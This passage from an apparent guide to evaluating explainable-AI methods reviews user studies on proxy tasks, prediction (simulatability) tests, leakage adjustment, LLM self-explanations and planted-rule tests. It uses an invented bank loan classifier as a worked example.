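A developer who ran only the proxy task would have found no difference in performance and chosen the similar plates because people preferred them. In the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates.

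Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision, but when making their own decision they can skim the explanation and accept the AI's advice. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, and those in the real task may have avoided this effort by trusting the AI. A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which forces them to pay attention, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. But the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only participants in the proxy task knew the true fat content.

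The better method also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with ingredient lists, similar plates raised the share of right answers by 15 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by three points when the AI was right. If both differences are real, ingredient lists would lead to more right answers overall with an AI that was right more than about 83% of the time. But the three-point loss could be due to chance, and the bank might care more about the rare mistakes.

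People with explanations gave more right answers (74%) than people with the recommendation alone (68%) or with no AI (46%). The evidence for the six-point gain is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent and only 19 of those people had no explanations. The comparison of the two kinds of explanation in cases where the AI was wrong doesn't have this flaw. The researchers also repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

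### Rules and examples for insulin doses

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured understanding and decisions in two separate experiments, each with 45 people in three groups. Participants imagined that they had diabetes and that a system was advising them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group got rules, for example, that the advice would have been different above a certain temperature. Another got examples of two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had. The control group got only the advice.

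In the first experiment, participants studied 18 cases and then worked through 30 new ones without explanations. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor that decided the system's advice. They were not detectably better at predicting the advice (p = 0.264), though their felt understanding of the system was higher than the control group's. Across all participants, felt understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007).

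In the second experiment, the system was right two thirds of the time, and participants learned during practice that it made mistakes. Both kinds of explanation made people follow its advice more often than the control group did, but neither led to significantly more correct decisions. The effect of rules on following advice was borderline (p = 0.049) and depended on excluding one participant who had rarely followed it.

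With 15 people per group, these experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or larger. They are therefore fairly good evidence that rules help people spot the deciding factor, because that effect was large, but poor evidence that explanations don't improve decisions.

One explanation method may do better than another because its layout is clearer. To reduce this risk, Van der Waa and colleagues revised both designs several times with experts, then asked participants to rate readability, organisation, language, images and colour. They didn't test whether the ratings differed between methods, and only people who had seen examples complained that the information was poorly arranged and not concise. Some of the advantage of rules may therefore come from presentation. The researchers add that examples may need a longer practice period, because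 people have to work out the rule for themselves.

### A direct test of preference

In a study of fake product reviews, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed people two explanations side by side and asked which was better. One highlighted words in the review according to their influence on a classifier. The other was a list of reasons written by ChatGPT, such as that the reviewer had bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. The researchers had first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and they told ChatGPT to reason in a similar way.

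In the main study, 166 people compared the two explanations for six reviews, using a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). On average, they favoured the written reasons on all six qualities, with mean scores from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction.

The researchers' tests treated the 996 sets of ratings as independent, although each person gave six. This overstates the precision of the results but doesn't change the conclusion. If each person counted only once, the interval for satisfaction would widen from 1.26–1.39 to about 1.17–1.49, still far from zero. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction for the six qualities, but satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so participants hardly distinguished between them. The study effectively has one strong finding about general preference and a weaker one about effort.

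This preference can't be attributed to content alone, because the explanations differed in other ways. The written explanation was much longer and was laid out as a tidy checklist in a box, while the highlighting in the paper's example appeared in a block of lower-case text without punctuation. The two explanations also came from different classifiers, and the researchers had asked ChatGPT to make its explanations easy to understand and trustworthy. Highlighting was a weak alternative, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they note that real and fake reviews use much the same words. A fairer test of the content would present the highlighted words in a checklist as long as the written explanation.

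The study also doesn't measure whether people got better at spotting fakes. Participants rated whether an explanation helped them to make a better decision, but the researchers didn't count right decisions or include a group without explanations. The language model had classified all the reviews in the study correctly, so no participant saw it explain a wrong classification. The study gives a clear answer to a shop that only wants to know which of these two displays its customers will like. The shop would need a different experiment to find out whether the written reasons would also persuade customers that a genuine review was fake.

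### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, who review online purchases that a model can't clearly classify as fraudulent or legitimate. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation of the score. The explanations came from three methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed six features in the same format, so layout couldn't favour any method.

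Adding the score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, though the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. (The later redesign's paper describes it as significant, but the original reports that it wasn't.)

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same three analysts and purchases they had not seen before. Half of the purchases in the first study were fraudulent, while the new study used the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could now pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 purchases instead of 200 or 300. The new study also added two conditions, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features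 such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp.

The redesign also measured the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would lose. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a missed fraud costs the shop more than a blocked honest purchase. To calculate the loss, the researchers estimated that missing a $100 fraud costs $300. They estimated that blocking an honest $100 purchase costs $80 on average, because the shop has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business.

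| Information shown | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Seconds per purchase, 15% fraud | Revenue lost, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | Not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
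| With irrelevant features | Not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the redesigned study, the score raised accuracy, and the explanations produced no detectable further improvement. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. In the first study, the score had lowered accuracy, and explanations had seemed to recover some of the loss.

LIME had the highest accuracy in the redesign and also the largest loss of revenue. These differences could be due to chance, but they show how the best-performing method can depend on the measure. Accuracy is an especially poor guide when fraud is rare. If 15% of purchases are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything will be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

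The analysts reported less confidence with random and irrelevant features than with real explanations, and considered the information much worse, but their decisions were about as good. Real explanations raised their confidence without improving their decisions. Analysts were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed so many things at once, we can't tell which change reversed the effect of the score. Some of the difference may also be chance, since the 51% in the first study comes from only 200 purchases and has a margin of error of about seven points either way. In the redesigned study, all the analysts went through the conditions in the same order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the useless ones last, so they may have been slower with SHAP because explanations were still new to them. The company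 also had only three analysts, so even with 500 purchases per condition, we can't tell how other analysts would have reacted.

The measure of speed also depends on the researchers' estimate that each purchase an analyst passed on created ten minutes of extra work, which they added to the total. The score cut the share of such purchases from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. The bank should test any such estimate by repeating the calculation with other plausible values.

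### Different users, different answers

In interviews after the redesign, one fraud analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another had carefully checked them against the data. Three colleagues in the same job differed this much, so lay people may be a poor guide to how professionals will use an explanation.

Knowledge of AI also makes a difference. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed videos of three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers to 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. The robots made identical moves. One gave reasons for its moves in plain language, one only announced them, and one displayed its numerical estimates of how good each possible move was. The numbers had no labels, so viewers couldn't tell what they stood for or which move each belonged to.

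Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were. The students clearly preferred the robot that gave reasons. The online workers liked it too, but on four of the five qualities they showed no significant preference for it over the robot that only announced its moves. The students also ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the announcing robot, while the online workers had no clear preference between the two on intelligence. Overall, the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about twice those of the online workers.

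The two groups were similar in age and education, but one consisted of students and the other of paid online workers, so AI knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Rankings also don't show who would have used the numbers better. Still, the result is a good reason for the bank's developers not to test explanations on each other. They might be impressed by the weights in Method A, such as −0.45 for missed payments, and not notice that officers get little from them.

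To test whether the gap between A and B is different for new and experienced officers, the bank would need about four times as many people in total as it would to detect a simple gap of the same size. If it can't recruit that many, it should test the officers who will use the explanations and be cautious about applying the result to anyone else.

### Repeating a comparison

In a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, Nava Tintarev pointed out that there are few replications in explainable AI. Tintarev discussed a series of replications with group recommenders, which are systems that suggest, for example, a restaurant to several people with different tastes. Tintarev highlighted design choices such as the baseline, whether each person sees one version or several, whether the judge belongs to the group, and the complexity of the task.

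Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tested whether explanations from this earlier work, which had mixed results for fairness and satisfaction, help people understand the recommender. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 271 people. Each participant saw how five fictional diners had rated ten restaurants and what the system recommended. The system chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating was highest, or the one with the most ratings above 3. Participants got no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or the sentence with a bar chart.

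Neither kind of explanation improved people's understanding, whether the researchers asked people how well they understood or tested them with six questions. The system's rule for choosing restaurants did affect both measures. With about 90 people for each kind of explanation, the study could reliably detect an effect of around 0.4 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

The baseline may explain much of this result. People without an explanation still saw all the ratings and the recommendation, so they could often have worked out the rule themselves. Some of the explanations also contained little information about the rule. For the rule about lowest ratings, the explanation was that no group member had a real problem with the restaurant, which isn't enough to work out how to compare two restaurants. The explanations might have worked better if they had been more precise,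 or if people couldn't see the ratings.

The bank can run its own small replication before it introduces the winning method. It would repeat the main comparison with officers who took no part in the first test and loans that nobody has seen, using the same measure and analysis. If A's lead over B shrinks from 1.3 loans to 0.3, much of the first result was probably due to luck.

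## Asking users to predict outputs on chosen inputs

The bank can also use a prediction test to check what its officers have learned. An officer's answer is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when the classifier is wrong. Researchers call a system simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs.

### Forward and counterfactual prediction

In forward prediction, users predict the output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this test in four steps:

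1. Users study 16 examples with the true answers and the system's outputs, but without explanations.
2. They predict the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs and can't look back at the examples.
3. They study the same examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

In counterfactual prediction, users see an input and the system's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. An officer might learn that the classifier declined the applicant who earns $42,000, then predict what it would have done if that applicant had missed no payments. Users make these predictions once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original output. The bank can test both feature lists and counterfactual explanations this way. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed that users change the input themselves until the output changes, but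 Hase and Bansal found predictions easier to collect on a large scale.

Forward prediction relies more on memory than counterfactual prediction does, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. Forward prediction suits a bank whose officers advise customers before they apply, when there is no output to explain. Counterfactual prediction is closer to the work of an officer who has an explanation on the screen and wonders how a smaller loan would change the output.

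### Calculating the gain

Users can often predict a system fairly well without help, so their accuracy with explanations means little by itself. The usual score is the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

In this invented example, three groups of officers predict the classifier's output for 16 applications, then study the examples again and repeat the predictions. Two groups get explanations the second time, and the third never gets any.

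| Group | Average right, first round | Average right, second round | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10.0 (62.5%) | 12.0 (75.0%) | 12.5 |
| Method B | 10.4 (65.0%) | 11.6 (72.5%) | 7.5 |
| No explanation | 10.0 (62.5%) | 10.8 (67.5%) | 5.0 |

The third group improved by five points just from seeing everything twice. Subtracting those five points leaves 7.5 for Method A and 2.5 for Method B. These are group averages, and a single officer's gain would be nearly meaningless. Someone who guesses on 16 two-way questions gets eight right on average, with a standard deviation of two, so a rise from 10 to 12 could easily be luck.

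### Choosing the inputs

If the classifier is usually right, an officer can score well by judging the applicants herself and ignoring the classifier. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs of each kind. The bank could do the same with 16 past loans: four good borrowers the classifier would approve, four good borrowers it would decline, four bad borrowers it would approve, and four bad borrowers it would decline. In counterfactual prediction, the change to the input should alter the output half the time, so that always answering "no change" scores 50%.

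Balancing makes the classifier's mistakes much more common than in practice. Suppose an officer correctly predicts 80% of the classifier's right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. She scores 60% on a balanced test, but if the classifier is right 90% of the time, she would correctly predict 76% of its outputs in ordinary work (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%). It's best to report accuracy on right and wrong outputs separately so that readers can work out either overall score.

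The test items must also differ from the explained ones. Hase and Bansal point out that some explanations include the system's output or its estimated probability, and that three earlier studies still asked people to predict the outputs being explained. Method B would have this problem, because an explanation of what would have led to approval reveals that the output was "decline".

Questions that everyone or no one gets right can't distinguish between explanation methods. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to predict four moves by an agent playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. The participants were split into eight groups with different combinations of explanations, but the groups' right-or-wrong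 scores did not differ significantly.

A pilot can catch such items, but it should include people who see explanations, since an item that nobody gets right without an explanation may be one where explanations help. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, ran a pilot with 80 computer science students. The students struggled with medical terms in a diabetes dataset and couldn't remember numerical thresholds, so the researchers switched to data about people's incomes, which consisted mostly of categories. The pilot's test items were picked at random and differed too much from the explained cases for students to apply what they had learned. For the main study, the researchers created items by making small changes to the explained cases, though they noted that items that are too similar make the test too easy.

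### Five explanation methods on reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two kinds of classifier. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used facts such as a person's occupation to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five explanation methods:

- LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and lists the most influential features with their weights.
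- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small changes that leads to the opposite output.
- Prototype shows the most similar of a set of typical cases, along with the features that matter most to the similarity. It is a classifier in its own right and explains its own outputs.
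- Composite combines the other four.

The researchers recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, excluded three, and tested ten of the rest a second time with different data and a different method. These 39 tests produced 2,166 responses, about half of them from forward prediction. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes.

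| Method | Gain, reviews | Gain, incomes | Gain, forward | Gain, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The gains are in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Only LIME on income data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual prediction (p = 0.032) had statistically significant gains, shown in bold. Showing people four explanations at once had no clear benefit.

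Even the two clear gains are less certain than they look, because each way of grouping the data involves ten comparisons and neither result would pass a Bonferroni correction for that many (p below 0.005). Most combinations of method and data also had only about three tests, so the margins of error are around nine points or more. The study therefore can't rule out useful gains from the other methods.

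Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but they had no group that repeated the test without explanations. This probably matters little for forward prediction, where the gains for the five methods average close to zero. In counterfactual prediction, all five methods show a gain, averaging six points, and some of it could come from users seeing the same items a second time.

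One item shows how an explanation can help users predict an output. The classifier had labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The changed version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME's weights showed that these two words had driven the positive output, which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Users gave five right answers out of six with LIME or Prototype explanations, compared with three out of six before seeing them.

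Another review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". Replacing these words with "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events" changed the output to negative. Anchor's explanation, that the output would probably stay positive as long as "bittersweet" was present, didn't help users predict the output without that word. LIME gave all the changed words tiny weights. Only seven of 13 people got this item right with explanations. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that no real reviewer would write such sentences, but they wanted to cover all the ways the classifier might behave.

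Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite were rated highest on average for both kinds of data, although Composite improved the accuracy of predictions about incomes by only 0.3 percentage points. In counterfactual prediction, where the researchers could match each rating to an answer, they found no evidence that higher ratings went with more right answers. A modest link remains possible, because for reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 could have gone with anything from a 2.9-point drop in percentage accuracy to a 5.2-point rise.

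### Asking questions or reading a report

In the main study by Mindlin and colleagues, 200 people recruited online learned about a classifier that predicted people's incomes. One group read a report containing all the explanations of each output. The other group got the same explanations one at a time from a chatbot by choosing questions from a list, such as which facts mattered most or what the classifier would predict if the person's age were different.

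All participants first made predictions about ten people by intuition alone. They then studied ten cases with explanations, and after each case they made a prediction about a slightly changed version of it. Finally, they predicted the classifier's outputs for the original ten people. Because some items were harder than others, the researchers scored participants with item response theory, which estimates item difficulty and participant ability together.

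The two groups started with similar intuition, but the dialogue group did better on the final test (p = 0.004). The p-value appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still good evidence. Based on the published test statistic, a random member of the dialogue group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence or in how well they felt they understood the classifier.

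The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or didn't finish. They also excluded people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random value that the explanations always presented as the least important fact. An attentive participant who misunderstood the explanations could fail this last check, so the results may not hold for users who find explanations difficult.

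The study also doesn't show why the dialogue helped. Choosing questions may have made people think harder, or the report may have given them too much to read at once. Within the dialogue group, people who asked more about individual facts tended to understand the classifier better (a correlation of 0.51), but this may be because keen participants asked more questions. The most successful participants asked many questions about changing one fact at a time, yet rated the answers the least useful kind of explanation.

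### Giving credit for near misses

A right-or-wrong score works well enough for a classifier with two outputs. In the board game that Koujalgi and colleagues used, the agent could choose from up to 36 squares, and someone who predicted its second choice got no more credit than someone who predicted its worst. The researchers propose a finer score, Loss in Value, based on the values that the agent itself gives to its options:

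loss in value = value of the option the system chose − value of the option the user predicted

In their game, a square's value is the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Suppose the agent chooses a square worth 0.60. A user who predicted a square worth 0.58 has a loss of 0.02, while a user who predicted one worth −0.10 has a loss of 0.70. If two squares have the same value and the agent picks one arbitrarily, a user who predicted the other has a loss of 0.

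In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) used this score to compare two versions of the explanations for such a game. Their 69 participants each made 17 predictions. The score differed visibly between the versions on six of the predictions, whereas right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference on only one. The researchers judged these differences from graphs, so some may be due to chance.

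The finer score revealed a problem with one explanation. The newer version included a list of the agent's top five options for its previous move, which many participants praised. For three of the six predictions, the game was still going the same way, and choosing from the list worked well. For the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list obsolete, but participants kept choosing from it. An average over all 17 predictions could have hidden this problem, since the list helped with some predictions and hurt with others.

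Partial credit doesn't always solve the problem of items that are too hard. Koujalgi and colleagues also gave predictions school grades based on where the agent ranked the predicted square. Two of the moves that almost nobody had predicted exactly then became too easy, because nearly everyone had chosen a highly ranked square. Only one of the four moves could still distinguish between the groups, and it gave the study's only significant result.

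The bank could use Loss in Value if its classifier gives a probability for each output. If a user predicts "approve" when the classifier gives "decline" a probability of 51%, the loss would be only 0.02, but it would be 0.90 if that probability were 95%.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can answer almost any question, so knowing its answer to just one is of limited use. An explanation of that answer should also help people predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does give that answer, the explanation has helped the reader predict it, even though the answer is false.

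To test an explanation, the researchers had language models write related questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it didn't. They scored the rest in two ways:

precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer ÷ all questions with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions with an implied answer

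For example, if an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is high if the six questions are very different from each other. An explanation about all meat would normally apply to more varied questions than one about pork.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored 77% both ways. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no.

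Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01). Noise in the ratings can't fully account for this, because different people's ratings correlated at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues did not, however, ask people to predict the answers without the explanations, so precision doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. Some of the questions may have been easy to guess. Bad explanations did score much lower. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

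In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer texts. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they divided each explanation into separate points and checked how many of them the model followed on a new input. For example, if the explanation was that a summary should include the key event and a quotation, a summary with only the key event would score 50%. Student annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations for two tasks.

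| Task | Explanation written | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the output | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical suggestions | After the output | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on skill than on those that depend on knowledge. But precision may be high for news simply because almost any summary includes the key event, so readers would expect it even without an explanation. The study could not test this because it had no condition without explanations. The procedure was also less reliable for the medical task, where the language model that divided explanations into points did so correctly for only 57% of them, compared with 96% for news.

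Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how much GPT-4's explanations improved users' predictions of its answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers wrote the follow-ups in seven ways and collected 100 predictions for each.

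| Type of follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed quantity ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

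The overall gain of two points is 14 more right answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve predictions is therefore too strong for the human results. The explanations greatly increased people's average confidence in their predictions, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, even though accuracy hardly improved.

Participants' accuracy in predicting the model's outputs depended far more on the type of follow-up question than on the explanation. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% across types, so a developer could make a model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing the questions. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. Sometimes explanations were persuasive but didn't help participants predict. One compared mail carriers with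 people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would consider police work dangerous.

Other researchers have language models make the predictions instead of people, with conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations helped for every model tested, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the explanations of two models that had not been trained for the purpose.

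### Answering the question instead of predicting the answer

People easily slip from predicting what a system will do to deciding what it should do. A lending officer who thinks an applicant deserves a loan may answer "approve" without considering the classifier. Schuff and colleagues suspected that their participants did this with restaurant reviews. Clear instructions help. For example, Hong and Roth told participants to predict what a "robot" would answer, not to give their own answer.

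The results can show whether the instructions worked. If an officer predicts 90% of the classifier's right outputs but only 15% of its wrong ones, she is probably judging the applicants herself. On a test with equal numbers of each, she scores about 53%, little better than guessing.

Another approach is to choose a task on which people have little intuition. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews. People spot these reviews with about 60% accuracy, while the study's two classifiers reached 88% and 90%. The bank can't do this, because it needs to know how explanations work for officers who already have opinions about loans.

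### Explanations that give away the answer

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the output without conveying how the system works. For example, "The answer is yes because yes fits best" would let anyone predict the output. Testing people on inputs other than the ones explained avoids most of this problem, but researchers who test a written explanation on its own input need to correct for leakage.

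Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised one. An observer predicts each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the observer is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers calculate the average gain from adding the explanation to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and give the two averages equal weight:

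leakage-adjusted simulatability = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) ÷ 2

In this invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak.

| Explanations | Accuracy from input alone | Accuracy from both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 70% | 100% | 30 |
| 20 non-leaking | 60% | 50% | −10 |

The ordinary gain is 22 points (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10), but the adjusted score is 10. Most of the apparent benefit came from explanations that gave away the answer, and the others misled the observer.

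The adjustment made a large difference. For one model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the observer predicted 94% of outputs with the explanations, yet the adjusted score was −15.8. Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer. To check it, they did the observer's task themselves on 600 cases. Their results matched the model's fairly well on which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53) but less well on which helped (0.29).

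An explanation that leaks the answer isn't necessarily bad. By the observer's measure, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another, because a good reason for an answer usually makes the answer obvious. Crowd workers also rated leaking explanations higher, but their ratings had no clear relation to the adjusted gain.

When there are only two outputs, an observer who learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the output correctly half the time, and the adjusted score counts the explanation as leaking after each lucky guess. It also gives a small non-leaking group as much weight as a large leaking one, which makes the score noisy.

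### What a good score can miss

A prediction test covers only the inputs in it. If the classifier behaves strangely on 1% of applications, a random set of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). The bank would need about 300 items for a 95% chance. Adding known problem cases and reporting them separately makes more sense. Chen and colleagues warn that the questions language models write probably don't cover everything an explanation applies to, and recommend that developers and users decide which inputs matter for their purpose.

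People can also predict outputs without knowing the reasons for them. An officer may have noticed that the classifier declines nearly everyone with two missed payments. If most of these applicants also have large debts, she could predict its outputs well while being wrong about which fact matters. Mindlin and colleagues therefore say their test measures functional understanding, which is enough to use a system, rather than structural understanding of how it works. Testers can make it harder to succeed for the wrong reason by changing one fact at a time or by asking officers to justify their answers.

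A prediction test can also miss something people have learned. In the study of fake hotel reviews, 173 participants predicted a classifier's output and then edited the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing the opinion of the hotel. They practised with explanations and took the test without them. One group practised with highlighted words and lists of the words most typical of fake and genuine reviews, which the researchers extracted from a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier.

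| Result in the study by Arora and colleagues | No explanation | Highlights and word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (practice and test) | 57% | 56% |
| Average fall in the classifier's confidence (test) | 9 points | 24 points |
| Reviews for which the edits reversed the output (test) | 12% | 32% |

These participants had learned which words influence the classifier, but not how all the words in a review combine to produce an output. Arora and colleagues recommend adding an editing task for this reason. The bank could ask officers to find the smallest change to an application that would turn a "decline" into an "approve". Declined applicants are likely to ask officers the same question.

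The study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that predicting an output is also a different skill from deciding whether to follow it. An officer who can always predict when the classifier will decline an applicant may still not know which of those applicants it should have approved.

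## Trying inputs for which the right explanation is known

A good score on a prediction test doesn't show that the explanation was true. To check whether it was, developers can run a known-answer test, in which they plant a rule in the data or the model and see whether the explanation method finds it.

### Planting a postcode rule

The full test has five steps:

1. Plant a rule or a false cue. A false cue is something that goes with a certain label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.
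2. Confirm that the model uses it.
3. Generate explanations.
4. Score the explanations against the planted answer.
5. Show them to users and see whether the users can find the cue.

In this invented example, the developers copy the bank's training data and add a sixth fact, the applicant's postcode area, which they assign at random. They relabel every application from Area 9 as "decline" and train a new classifier on the altered data.

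To confirm that the classifier uses the rule, they take 200 applications it approves and change only the postcode to Area 9. The output switches to "decline" for 188 of them (94%). For 180 of the 188, no change to the other five facts brings back "approve". The postcode alone settles these 180 cases, so it should top Method A's feature list. The score is the hit rate:

hit rate = lists with the planted fact at the top ÷ lists where it should be at the top

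If the postcode comes first in 144 of the 180 lists, the hit rate is 80%. With lists in random order, it would be about 17%, because there are six facts.

The developers also need a control classifier, trained on the same postcodes but with the original labels. Suppose that changing the postcode hardly ever alters its output, yet Method A ranks the postcode first for 54 of the same 180 applications, a false alarm rate of 30%. Method A is then only 2.7 times as likely (80% ÷ 30%) to rank the postcode first when the classifier relies on postcodes as when it doesn't. An officer who sees the postcode ranked first therefore has a reason to investigate, but not proof that the classifier relies on it.

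A counterfactual from Method B counts as a hit if it changes the postcode. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) has an example with photos of faces. The counterfactual that switched the output from "not smiling" to "smiling" had the same expression but a more opaque watermark, which suggests that the classifier had learned to use the watermark.

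### Expectations by construction and by intuition

An evaluator can also score explanations against what people find sensible. The bank's officers, who don't know about the planted rule, would expect missed payments to be listed first. Suppose Method A lists missed payments first in 27 of the 180 cases, and a broken method does so in all 180.

| Method | Score against the planted rule | Score against officers' expectations |
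|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 15% |
| Broken method | 0% | 100% |

The second key rewards plausible explanations. Method A loses marks for accurately describing a badly behaved classifier, while a method that ignores the classifier gets full marks.

This mistake is easy to make with images. As *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, a classifier that labels a photo "bird" may also rely on the background, so checking a heatmap against the bird's outline isn't a valid test. The paper instead uses shapes with random colours and positions on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, where the background shouldn't help identify the shape.

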